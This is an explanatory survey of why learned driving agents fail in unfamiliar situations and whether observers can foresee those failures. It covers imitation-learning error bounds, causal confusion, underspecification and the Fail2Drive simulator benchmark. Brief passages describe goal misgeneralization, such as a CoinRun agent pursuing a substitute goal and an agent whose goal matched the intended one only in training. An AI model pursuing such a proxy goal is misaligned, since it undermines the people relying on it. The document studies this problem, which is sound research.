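# How learned driving and control agents fail in unfamiliar situations, and whether people can foresee it

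## Learned drivers, unfamiliar situations and what it means to foresee a failure

A learned driving agent is a program that repeatedly observes its surroundings and chooses how to steer, accelerate and brake, following a rule learned from data rather than written by a programmer. Such agents drive cars in racing games, in simulators and on public roads. They usually drive well in situations like the ones they learned from, but they can fail in different ones, such as when they meet a new kind of obstacle or the car is half off the tarmac. Whether people can foresee these failures matters when someone has to take over the wheel, approve a vehicle for the road or decide whether to ride in one.

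CarRacing, a simple top-down driving game that researchers use as a test bed, illustrates most of the problem. According to its official description, the Farama Foundation's *Car Racing*, the agent receives a colour image of 96 by 96 pixels and returns three numbers, for steering, gas and brake. It loses 0.1 points per frame and gains 1000/N points for each of the N tiles of road it visits, so an agent that covers the whole track in 732 frames scores 1000 − 73.2 = 926.8. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, took an agent that had already learned this game and put it into a modified version with new types of road and red obstacles, where it failed. They showed people ten scenes from the ordinary game and ten from the modified one, and asked them to rate on a five-point scale whether the car would drive safely. Someone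 looking at a red block on the track has to judge whether the agent's training gave it any reason to steer around the block, which the picture does not show. A human driver would swerve without thinking, but this agent had never lost points for hitting anything.

### How a driving agent works and learns

Engineers have traditionally split driving into stages. In the division described in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues, 2021), perception finds the road surface and the objects on it, localisation fixes the car's own position, planning chooses a route and a path through the traffic, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and brake movements. A modular system like this lets an engineer ask which stage went wrong, but its weakness is in how the stages fit together. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*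 (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a perception stage may achieve excellent detection scores that have little to do with good planning, and that the planner may work from a simplified picture that has lost information present in the raw sensor data.

An end-to-end system replaces the modular stack with one network, or several trained together, that turns sensor data into a driving action or a short planned path. Early versions went straight from camera image to steering angle. Many current ones still compute a map of occupied space or a list of nearby vehicles first, and Guan and colleagues count them as end-to-end because all the parts are trained to improve the final plan. Engineers can inspect these intermediate results, but an end-to-end system's failures can still be harder to trace than those of a modular stack. In either design, the policy is the rule that turns an observation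 into an action.

*Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) names imitation learning and reinforcement learning as the two most prominent approaches to end-to-end driving. Imitation learning, the commoner of the two, trains the policy to copy recorded expert actions. For every recorded frame the training procedure compares the policy's output with what the expert did and adjusts the network to shrink the difference. Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, for instance, minimise

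L = λ₁ · MSE(steering) + λ₂ · MSE(throttle),

where MSE is the mean squared difference between the recorded value and the policy's, and the two λs are fixed weights. The formula has no term for collisions. An agent trained this way avoids them only in so far as the experts did, in situations that the recordings contain. Copying also leaves an ambiguity at every junction, where the same image can go with a left turn or a right turn; conditional imitation learning resolves it by giving the policy a navigation command along with the image.

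Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no expert. The agent tries actions, usually in a simulator, and training favours those that lead to a high return. The return is a sum of rewards, G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. What the agent learns depends on what it is rewarded for and which situations it encounters during training.

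A proper test has to let the agent drive. *Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines an open-loop test as one that scores the policy's output against a recorded expert's future and never feeds that output back into the environment. In a closed-loop test, each action changes what the agent sees next. The two kinds of test can give very different results. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared published results for seven driving systems and found no significant rank correlation between distance from the expert's path and closed-loop driving score (ρ = −0.36, p = 0.43). The system that stayed closest to the expert's path had the second-worst driving score. However, smaller distances did tend to go with higher scores, and a sample of seven systems is small enough that the test could have missed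 a modest real link.

A newer open-loop score, which checks for collisions, leaving the road and progress, tracked closed-loop results much more closely across eight systems (ρ = 0.90). It still ranked one very cautious planner third, while the closed-loop test ranked it fifth because it lost points for driving too slowly. Wang and colleagues also cite an earlier demonstration in which a small network given only the car's own speed and acceleration, with no view of the road, matched the best open-loop scores.

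Open-loop testing is especially unsuited to studying unfamiliar situations because it returns the agent to the expert's path at every frame, so the agent's mistakes don't affect what it encounters next. Closed-loop simulation is also limited, because simulated traffic and sensors differ from real ones.

### What counts as unfamiliar

An agent's training distribution is the range of situations it learned from and how often each occurred. A situation is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it never or almost never appears in the training distribution, and a distribution shift is a difference between the situations met in training and those met in use. Whether a situation is OOD therefore depends on how the agent was trained. The red obstacles were OOD for the agent that Vamshi and Yang tested, but they would have been far less unfamiliar to the agent in *Improving Environment Robustness of Deep Reinforcement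 Learning Approaches for Autonomous Racing* (2023), which learned in a version of CarRacing with rectangular obstacles on the track and lost 50 points for each collision.

Shifts differ in what they change. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, break one step of an agent's life into a state s, an observation o, an action a, a next state s′ and a reward r, and write the probability of the whole step as

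p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′).

They define a shift as a change in one or more of these factors: where a run begins, how the sensors render the scene, how the hardware carries out the policy, how the world responds to an action, or what earns reward. In the benchmarks and grid-world experiments they examined, the ranking of training methods depended on which factor had shifted. A claim that an agent is "robust" therefore holds only for the changes it was tested on.

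A coarser sorting is more useful to a person watching a car. The simplest kind of shift is a change in appearance, such as rain, dusk or a recoloured track, which alters the image but may leave the right action the same. A new object is more serious because the car may need to respond to it. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) gives the example of a kangaroo in front of a car whose training data contained the usual urban mix of cars and pedestrians. A new layout can consist entirely of familiar things. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Human-Like Driving Policies in Collision Avoidance Tasks* (2020) describes an agent that had learned to avoid obstacles but failed when they stood on sharp bends, a combination absent from its training. Moving to a new place tends to involve several kinds of change at once. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous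 Systems* (2025) describes a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where the vehicles, weather and road layout are all different.

Sometimes the situation demands a behaviour the system never learned. *Forecasting the Past* (2026), a study of software that predicts vehicles' paths, creates such cases by removing whole manoeuvres from the training data and then testing on them. In other cases, the vehicle changes while the road stays the same. In *Super-Human Performance in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a racing agent suddenly had less tyre friction, a change an onlooker could not have seen by looking at the track or the car. The agent corrected its line everywhere except in the three sharpest curves.

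An agent can also put itself in an unfamiliar situation. A slight steering error takes an imitation-trained car towards the verge, where the expert never drove, so no recorded example shows how to get back. Wibowo and colleagues would not call this a distribution shift, because nothing in the world, the sensors or the hardware has changed. Guan and colleagues treat the gap between the states experts visit and those the learner produces as a key difficulty for imitation learning. The disagreement is mostly about words, but it matters in practice because a tester who varies only weather, objects and roads may miss such failures. An observer on an ordinary street in sunshine also gets little visible warning of them.

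Situations can be unfamiliar to different degrees. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) trains a simulated race car with one other vehicle on the road and tests it with up to two, three, four and five. Mallak and Maalouf count how many of five factors (scene, season, weather, time of day, other road users) differ from training, but in their closed-loop results this count is a poor guide to how much performance drops. Among single changes, going from dry weather to rain reduced their policies' success by about 7% on average, going from country to city or from day to night by about 31%, and going from autumn to spring by about 85%. Changing to both city and night reduced success by 28.6%, less than either change alone, while changing from spring to summer and from day to night together reduced it by 81%. The autumn-to-spring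 figure looks odd because going from summer to spring brought a reduction of only 15%, and it may be due more to particular recordings and models than to the season.

Counting changed pixels does not predict failure any better. An obstacle five pixels square changes only 25 of the 9,216 pixels in a CarRacing image, under 0.3%, but the car has to swerve, while a recoloured background changes most of the pixels and requires no response. The outcome depends on how closely the scene resembles familiar ones in the features the policy responds to, and nobody can identify those features by looking at the scene. An unfamiliar input also does not always end badly, since a car that misreads an object may slow down for some other reason. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar case for judging the competence of the whole robot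 in OOD conditions, and not only the reliability of one learned part.

### Who has to foresee a failure, and how to score them

An observer here is anyone who watches or supervises an agent and judges what it will do. The observer relies on a mental model, a working idea of how the agent decides. A safety driver, who sits in a test vehicle and takes over when it drives unsafely, may have a second or less to act on that idea. Kenny (2024) notes that an opaque planner makes it hard for the person behind the wheel to anticipate failure. The owner of a partly automated car has much the same job without the training. A passenger in a driverless taxi can do little except ask the car to stop or decline to ride in it. A remote operator sees the road through the vehicle's cameras, with some delay. An engineer has recordings and days to study them, and wants to know which kinds of situation will cause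 trouble. Atakishiyev and colleagues add regulators and insurers to the list, and observe that an explanation that satisfies a layperson will not give an engineer enough detail for debugging.

Researchers can measure foresight by having observers commit to an answer before they know the outcome. Balali, Hudspeth and colleagues, working with robot navigation and object detection, measure how well people predict when a robot will fail, then ask them for the reason and a possible fix. Predicting failure requires only a yes or no, while predicting the next action requires saying, for example, whether a car will brake, swerve or carry on. When there are dozens of possible actions, even a well-informed observer will often miss the exact one, so a sensible score gives some credit for near misses. Skill at one task does not guarantee skill at the other, since someone can predict nearly every action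 of a car on quiet roads and still miss the rare moment when it goes wrong.

Suppose an observer judges 20 runs, of which 10 end in failure.

| | Agent failed | Agent drove safely |
|---|---|---|
| Observer flagged the run | 8 | 3 |
| Observer did not flag it | 2 | 7 |

The hit rate is the share of failures that the observer flagged, 8/10 = 0.8. The false-alarm rate is the share of safe runs that the observer flagged, 3/10 = 0.3. Neither rate means much alone. A person with no insight into the agent can get a hit rate of 1.0 by flagging every run, but their false-alarm rate will also be 1.0. The important measure is the difference between the two rates, which here is 0.5.

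When failures are rare, as they are on the road, the same rates produce a much larger share of false alarms than in a balanced test. In the example, 8 of the 11 flags are correct. If only one run in 1,000 failed, the same observer would flag 8 of the 10 failures in 10,000 runs, along with 2,997 runs in which nothing was wrong. A safety driver with those rates would take over unnecessarily in about three of every ten runs.

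When observers give probabilities, researchers can check their calibration. Of the runs that an observer gives a 70% chance of failure, about 70% should fail. Calibration is not enough, since a person who answers "50%" every time in a test where half the runs fail is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish the runs that fail from those that succeed. Researchers must choose a cut-off to get a hit rate from five-point ratings, such as those Vamshi and Yang collected, because these ratings are neither flags nor probabilities. A group that gives lower ratings overall may simply be warier.

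Trust, a readiness to rely on the agent, and satisfaction, a liking for the explanation, can both rise without people getting better at predicting what the agent will do. Atakishiyev and colleagues count greater trust among the benefits of explanation and cite an experiment that found it. But greater trust is the wrong result when the car is about to hit an obstacle. The better aim is trust that matches the agent's reliability. Kenny, Tucker and Shah (2023) call this trust calibration in *Towards Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning with Human-Friendly Prototypes*, and report having improved it in a user study.

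### The families of explanation

Researchers have tried to improve observers' mental models in several ways. The simplest is example behaviour, where people watch recordings of the agent at work and draw their own conclusions. Prototypes are stored example situations that the agent compares with the present one to choose an action, and the observer can look at the same comparison. Highlighted inputs mark the parts of the camera image that most influenced the action. Altered scenes, or counterfactuals, show what would have to be different for the car to drive on instead of stopping. Rules restate the policy in a readable form such as a decision tree, though Vamshi and Yang consider this impractical when the agent works from raw pixels. Concepts are human-readable categories used inside or alongside the policy, such as "approaching pedestrians", an example from a September 2026 MIT News article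 on one such system. Language explanations are whole sentences, such as "stopping because the red signal is on".

An explanation of any of these kinds can be persuasive and still misdescribe the agent. It is faithful only if it names what determined the decision. Guan and colleagues list a mismatch between explanation and action among the risks of driving models that produce language. If a car's display shows a red light as the reason for stopping when the policy was responding to the brake lights ahead, the driver will expect the car to stop at the next red light, even if no cars are in front of it.

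## Theory: why good driving on familiar roads does not settle behaviour elsewhere

A policy trained to copy an expert can still drive badly even if it almost always matches the expert on recorded drives, for two reasons. Its own mistakes take the car to places the recordings do not cover, and several different rules for choosing an action may fit the recordings equally well. Since 2010, researchers have worked out in some detail the mathematics of how such mistakes compound. The argument about competing rules is simpler and matters more for predicting failures.

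### How small mistakes compound

Suppose a policy disagrees with the expert in a fraction ε of the situations that the expert meets. A drive lasts T steps, and each step on which the car does something the expert would not have done counts as one mistake. If mistakes did not affect which situations the car met later, the expected number of mistakes would be Tε. With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, which is 100 seconds of driving at ten decisions a second, that is one mistake per drive.

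But a mistake can put the car on the verge, where the expert never drove. The error rate of 0.001 is an average over the expert's situations, so the rate on the verge could be anything up to 1. Another mistake is more likely there and takes the car further from anything in the recordings. In a bad case the car never recovers, and a first mistake at step t adds a point for each of the T − t + 1 steps from t to the end. If the chance of a first mistake is 0.001 at every step, the expected total over 1,000 steps is about 368 points.

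It can get worse if the mistakes come early. An average error rate of ε over T steps is compatible with a probability Tε of going wrong on the very first step and no mistakes later on the expert's path. The car then loses all T points with probability Tε, which gives an expected cost of T × Tε = T²ε. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved that this is also the limit:

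J(π) ≤ J(π\*) + T²ε,

where J is the expected total cost of a drive, π is the copied policy and π\* is the expert.

With ε = 0.001 and T = 1,000, the bound allows T²ε = 1,000 extra penalty points. A drive of 1,000 steps cannot incur more than that anyway, so the bound rules nothing out. In general, it becomes uninformative once T reaches 1/ε. To guarantee at most 10 extra points over the same drive, the policy would need an error rate of one in 100,000. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) also cites a milder example, in which a program predicts a sequence from its own previous outputs and its error rate rises towards one half. The paper's formula for this example gives about 284 mistakes at the same ε and T.

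### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

The same work by Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation), which collects the missing recordings. The expert drives first, and the training procedure fits a policy to the resulting data. That policy then drives, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action they would have taken. The procedure adds these labelled situations to the earlier data, trains a new policy on all of it, and repeats. In the early rounds the expert can keep partial control, so that a poor policy does not fill the dataset with situations a better one would never reach.

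For a policy trained this way, the extra cost over T steps is at most about uTε, plus a constant. Here ε is the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the cost counts disagreements with the expert, u is at most 1, so an error rate of 0.001 over 1,000 steps gives a bound of about 1, compared with 1,000 under the earlier bound. If each error took five steps to correct, the bound would be about 5. If an error cannot be corrected, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over the earlier bound disappears.

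The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage. An error rate of 0.001 is harder to reach on the learner's situations than on the expert's, because the policy must learn to recover from mistakes as well as drive normally. The theorem also assumes that the number of training rounds grows roughly in proportion to uT. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) describes how constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes the machine oscillate, so experts struggle to label it with useful corrections. A variant called HG-DAgger lets the expert decide when to take over, but long stretches of expert control can take the machine away from the states its policy would have visited. Training with a real car also exposes the person inside to the policy's mistakes.

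### When plain copying is good enough

Plain copying often works better than the quadratic bound suggests. In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) attribute the difference largely to how well the expert's driving covers the situations the learner meets. If the learner is never more than C times as likely as the expert to be in any given situation, the extra cost is at most TCuε. With C = 10, u = 1 and the same ε and T as before, that is 10 points. An expert who sometimes drifts towards the edge and steers back is therefore a better teacher than one who always holds the centre of the lane. If the expert never visits the verge but the learner does, C is infinite. If the network also cannot represent the expert's rule exactly, quadratic growth is then unavoidable in the worst case without more expert labels.

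If the network can represent the expert's rule, enough data can reduce the error towards zero. Spencer and colleagues found that popular imitation benchmarks were easy in this way, and that plain copying did very well on them. Good scores on those benchmarks are therefore poor evidence of how well a system will handle harder driving.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, made the favourable case precise. (Behaviour cloning is the field's name for plain imitation from recordings.) Their analysis uses the log loss, −log π(a | o), which becomes very large when the policy gives a low probability to the action a that the expert took after observation o. Suppose that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the set Π of candidate policies includes the expert's rule. Then with n recorded drives, and with probability at least 1 − δ, the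 policy falls short of the expert by at most the order of

R · log(|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the most reward that one drive can bring and |Π| is the number of candidates. T does not appear. It can still enter through R, if every step earns a reward, or through |Π|, if the policy uses separate parameters at every step. With a single set of parameters and a reward for each step, the shortfall grows in proportion to T and not to its square.

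This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's result. They took a per-step error rate as given and asked how much total error it could cause. Foster and colleagues asked how many recordings are needed to make it unlikely that the car leaves the expert's path at any point in the drive, and a car that stays on the path has no errors to compound. If the expert's choices vary at random, the general error bound shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recordings.

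Driving may not meet these conditions. A human driver hears sirens and checks mirrors, and if the network lacks that information, no setting of its parameters can reproduce what the driver did. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) studies this case, in which the expert's rule is not among the candidates the learner chooses from. Error amplification can then be avoided in principle, but computationally efficient methods can reduce it only so far.

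Human drivers also make slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models an expert who takes the intended action with probability 1 − η and a corrupted one with probability η, and asks how a learner can match the expert without the slips. If the learner has only recordings, the number of drives it needs can grow exponentially with their length, T steps, once η exceeds roughly 1/T. This is because long drives without a slip become rare. At a slip rate of 1%, only about one drive in 23,000 would run for 1,000 steps without one. If the learner can ask the same unreliable expert what to do in the situations it reaches itself, the number grows only polynomially. The experiments were on arithmetic and language tasks, so the size of the effect in driving is an open question.

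### Steering is a continuous quantity

The results so far mostly treat an action as either right or wrong. A steering angle lies on a continuous scale, so a copied policy will practically never match it exactly and would count as wrong at every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, show that the reassuring guarantees do not carry over to continuous actions. They construct control systems in which disturbances die away on their own and the expert acts smoothly and predictably. Even there, any smooth, deterministic policy that learns from the expert's recordings can still develop an error that grows exponentially with the length of the run. At an invented growth rate of 1% per step, a deviation of one millimetre would reach about 21 metres after 1,000 steps.

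The proof uses two systems, each with its own expert. The learner cannot tell from the recordings which system it is in, and the corrections that stabilise one system destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both but would not copy the expert, so any learner that does copy the expert will destabilise one of them. The proof shows that such systems exist, but not that a car on a motorway is one of them.

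There are ways to limit this growth in errors, and some were already common in robotics. One is action chunking, in which the policy commits to several actions at a time before taking in new observations. Another is to disturb the controls slightly while the expert drives, so that the recordings include corrections. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, prove that chunking prevents errors from growing exponentially if the system settles down without feedback, and that disturbing the expert can work in systems that do not. On a simulated running robot, simply disturbing the controls did about as well as methods that query the expert repeatedly.

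The best remedy for a car probably depends on what its policy outputs. A car that points slightly out of its lane keeps drifting if the wheel is held still, so a policy that steers directly needs the disturbed recordings. If the policy outputs a short path and a conventional controller follows it, the controller supplies some of the stability that chunking requires.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) quantifies how much action chunking can limit the growth of errors. If a policy sees only the current state, its error can grow by a factor of 2^H over H steps. If it commits to chunks of k actions, the growth has a bound of order (k + 1)^(H/k). Over 24 steps, that is about 16.8 million without chunking and 729 with chunks of eight. A policy that picks each action from an older observation gets the same reduction, so the gain seems to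 come from predicting from past states, not from committing to several actions at once.

Rounding steering to a fixed set of angles does not remove the problem either. *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) finds that, in general, the unavoidable error scales with the horizon times the sum of the statistical error and the rounding error.

### Causal confusion

A policy can also fail because it responds to the wrong part of its input. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One network's images include the windscreen and the dashboard, while the other's have the dashboard masked out. Both networks fit the recordings well, but only the one trained with the dashboard masked drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on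 when the driver brakes, and the network whose images include the light has learned to brake when it is on.

The rule "brake if the light is on" works very well on recordings. Suppose that 1,000 frames contain five stops and that the light lags the pedal by one frame. The rule is then wrong in the five frames where braking starts and the five where it ends, and right in the other 990. But the pedestrian's safety depends on the frames where braking starts. When the policy drives, nobody else presses the pedal first, so the light stays off and the car does not brake.

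The brake light is a shortcut, a cue that accompanies the right action in training but is not the reason for it. When the light is part of the input, training can easily reduce the policy's error by relying on it, but the light stops being a reliable cue as soon as the policy's own actions control it. Extra information can therefore make a policy that copies an expert worse. De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding the previous action to the input in several control tasks. In the video game Pong, the policy with the extra information had a lower error on unseen expert recordings but a lower score when it played.

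They also reproduce results from an earlier driving experiment in the game *Grand Theft Auto V*. A policy that received the car's past positions predicted held-out expert actions better than one that did not (perplexity 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But it drove only about half as far, needed more interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and had more collisions (6.5 against 3.4). The collision counts varied so much that they are weak evidence on their own.

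A policy that sees the past can learn to simply repeat its previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Spencer and colleagues describe a car at a yellow light that brakes once by mistake and then keeps braking, because braking usually followed braking in the recordings it was trained on.

De Haan and colleagues argue that distribution shift often causes failures because the policy has mistaken an effect for a cause. Spencer and colleagues reject this diagnosis. They argue that the network in these experiments can observe all the relevant variables, so nothing is confounded in the technical sense, and that plain copying would find the right rule given unlimited data covering every situation. They attribute the failures to limited data or a limited network, made worse by feedback from the policy's actions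 to its inputs. The two explanations imply different remedies, but under both, a cue can work very well on recordings and fail when the policy takes control.

Removing the suspect cue does not always help. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a study of a learned flight controller, the policy copied the last velocity command it had sent. When the researchers withheld that command, the policy relied on the measured velocity instead. De Haan and colleagues propose training a policy that works with any subset of the inputs, then finding the right subset by asking the expert or by trying the candidates and comparing their rewards. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) still lists shortcut learning as an open problem in end-to-end driving. It adds that if a driving model improves after gaining language abilities, researchers cannot tell from standard driving scores whether it now reasons about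 causes or has found new shortcuts in the language.

### Two policies that agree everywhere in training

The policy learns to rely on the brake light because the light predicts the expert's action so well in training. In other cases, the right cue and the wrong one fit the training data equally well. According to the underdetermination argument, two policies can choose the same action in every training situation, and so have the same error, the same reward and the same score on any test drawn from familiar roads, yet act differently elsewhere.

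In an invented example, a car learns to drive on grey roads between green fields, and every pixel of its camera image is either grey or green. Policy A steers towards grey. It subtracts the share of grey in the left half of the image from the share in the right half, and steers right if the result is positive. Policy B steers away from green by subtracting the share of green on the right from the share on the left. Since every pixel that is not grey is green, the two policies always get the same result. If the road fills 40% of the left half and 70% of the right, A computes 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3 and B computes 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. If the same road were brown, A would compute 0 and no longer steer right, while B would still compute 0.3 and steer right as before.

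| Invented scene, with the road bending right | Policy A (towards grey) | Policy B (away from green) |
|---|---|---|
| Grey road, green fields (training) | 0.3, turns right | 0.3, turns right |
| Brown road, green fields | 0, goes straight on | 0.3, turns right |
| Grey road, brown fields | 0.3, turns right | 0, goes straight on |
| Brown road, green fields, grey rubble covering 10% of the left half | −0.1, turns left | 0.2, turns right |

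Neither policy is the robust one. A fails when the road changes colour and B fails when the fields do.

Real training procedures leave this kind of freedom too. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained models that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that sets a network's starting values. The models did equally well on held-out data but differed on tests that changed the inputs. They classified images, text and medical records rather than driving, but the freedom comes from how networks learn, not from the subject matter. A driver's experience with a car may therefore not carry over to a retrained version of its software, even if both versions pass the same tests.

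The same argument applies to reinforcement learning, because a reward can fit more than one goal. In the game CoinRun, for example, an agent learned to run to the end of the level and ignore the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) divides game levels into those that distinguish the intended goal from a substitute and those that do not. An agent pursuing the substitute can score highly on every level of the second kind.

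### What an observer can and cannot infer

A person who watches the invented car drive 1,000 perfect laps on grey roads between green fields learns nothing about whether it follows policy A or policy B, because each lap is equally probable under both. Someone who began by thinking A twice as likely as B should still think so. They have good reason to expect another perfect lap on a grey road, but the laps don't help them predict what the car will do on a brown one. The danger is that 1,000 good laps feel like evidence about both kinds of road. A single lap on a brown road would show which policy the car follows, so the limit applies only to watching familiar behaviour.

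Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, prove a general version for agents that choose the best action according to an internal model of the world. In their example, a medical system's internal model is exactly right about how two treatments work on ordinary patients, but the system must now choose between them for patients whose blood pressure another drug has altered. Two internal models fit all the observations. In one, the first treatment works for 20% of these patients and the second for 80%, while in the other, the first works for 80% and the second for 40%. The two models lead to opposite choices, and no one can tell from the system's past behaviour which model it has.

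Bellot and colleagues give a condition under which someone who has observed an agent can rule out some of its actions in changed circumstances. The condition is easier to meet when the changed circumstance was already common in training. However, their result assumes the observer knows that the agent is competent and always picks the action its model rates best. Neither is guaranteed for a driving policy, and without these assumptions an observer can rule out at most the same actions.

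Good behaviour under many different changes is more informative. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that an agent must have learned an approximately correct causal model of its environment if it performs well across a large enough set of distribution shifts. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that the proof takes the agent's goal as given, and that an agent with an accurate model of the world may still pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

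An observer could also try to predict the agent's behaviour from how it was trained. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes this approach across more than 100 training procedures, with over 250 unfamiliar environments for each. The approach suits engineers better than passengers, who seldom know how a car's software was trained.

A faithful explanation can do what the 1,000 laps cannot. "Steers towards grey" and "steers away from green" describe identical laps, but they give opposite forecasts for the brown road. To turn the explanation into a forecast, though, the observer needs to know several other things:

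- How the cue behaves in the new scene. With grey rubble beside the brown road, policy A turns towards the rubble, and an observer who has not noticed it will expect the car to go straight on. The camera's colours count here, not the ones a person sees.
- What the policy does when the cue is missing. Policy A goes straight on, but another grey-seeking policy might stop or repeat its last action.
- Whether other cues also matter, and which one wins when they conflict.
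- Whether the resulting action is dangerous. Going straight on is harmless until the road bends.

An explanation that highlights the edge of the road would fit either policy, since grey meets green there. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a stronger result about methods that score each input feature's influence on the output. The result covers two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, whose scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on some baseline. Two models as flexible as ordinary neural networks can have identical scores on an input and respond in completely different ways when a feature changes. Without further assumptions, a user who relies on the scores alone may do no better than guessing at how a model will respond. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the feature and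 running the model many times, which for the invented car means recolouring the road in a simulator.

Even a perfect explanation covers only the policy it describes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) notes that another training run could produce an equally good model that works differently inside. If an update changed a car from following grey to avoiding green, a driver who had learned the old rule would need to be told.

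### Why a bound cannot name the dangerous input

An observer cannot use these results to predict at which bend or obstacle a particular car will fail. The error rate ε is an average, so a policy that spreads its mistakes evenly across all roads can have the same ε and the same bound as one that makes them all at unlit junctions. The other quantities are hard to obtain in advance. To calculate C, for example, an engineer would need to know where the learner will go, which is part of what they are trying to find out.

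The negative results have a different limitation, which is that they don't establish how often ordinary training produces a policy that fails, or in which situations. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that copying can fail badly in some systems, and the underdetermination argument shows that a second policy could fit the same recordings. To find out whether brown roads are a problem, an engineer has to test the car on one, preferably in simulation.

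## Simulator tests of driving models on new obstacles, blocked roads and lane departures

CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, lets researchers put obstacles such as a crocodile or a brick wall on the road without endangering anyone. But most CARLA tests show little about how models handle unfamiliar situations, because they reuse scenes and objects from the models' training, and a model can score well by memorising them. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests models on new scenes, each paired with a familiar scene at the same location.

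### How Fail2Drive isolates a change

The test, released in April 2026, has 100 pairs of routes. Both routes in a pair have the same stretch of road, starting point and traffic. The familiar route contains a situation that comes with CARLA, such as a construction site in the car's lane, and the other route changes one thing about it, such as removing the warning sign. If CARLA has no counterpart to the new situation, as with a wall across the road, the familiar route is the same road with nothing on it. If a model regularly completes the familiar route and crashes on the other, the change is very probably the cause.

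The 17 classes of new situation are all set in Town 13, a large CARLA map with housing, industrial districts and countryside. The routes average only 219 metres, which makes it easy to trace a failure to one situation but leaves little time for errors to compound.

Fail2Drive uses two standard scores. The success rate (SR) is the percentage of routes that the car finishes in time without any infraction. The driving score (DS) gives partial credit. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BLUE*, set out the formula, which for a single route is

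DS = RC × p₁ × p₂ × …,

where RC is the percentage of the route that the car covers and each p is a penalty factor, at most 1, for one infraction. If a collision carried a factor of 0.6, a car that finished the route after one collision would score 60, and after two it would score 36. Neither run would count as a success. Gerstenecker and colleagues also combine the two scores in their harmonic mean,

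HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR),

which stays closer to the lower of the two. A driving score of 71.7 and a success rate of 55.0%, for example, give 62.2. If the success rate is zero, the harmonic mean is zero too, however high the driving score.

### How far performance falls

The seven learned models in the test receive very different inputs. Some have only cameras, and one also has LiDAR, a laser scanner that measures distances. PlanT 2.0 needs no sensors because the simulator gives it the true position of each object.

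| Driving system | Input | Success, familiar routes | Success, changed routes | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% |
| ORION | Six cameras, with a language model | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera, with a language model | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% |
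| TransFuser++ | Camera and LiDAR | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Object positions from the simulator | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% |
| Rule-based expert | Full simulator data | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% |

The learned models' success rate fell by 22.8% on average in relative terms, from about 63% of routes to about 48%. ORION's success rate fell the least, but that is not necessarily a good sign, because it already failed on nearly half of the familiar routes.

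The rule-based expert's performance barely fell, but Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new situations, to check that each route was drivable. Its result shows that a car with the right information and rules can complete the routes, and is only weak evidence that rules cope better with the unexpected.

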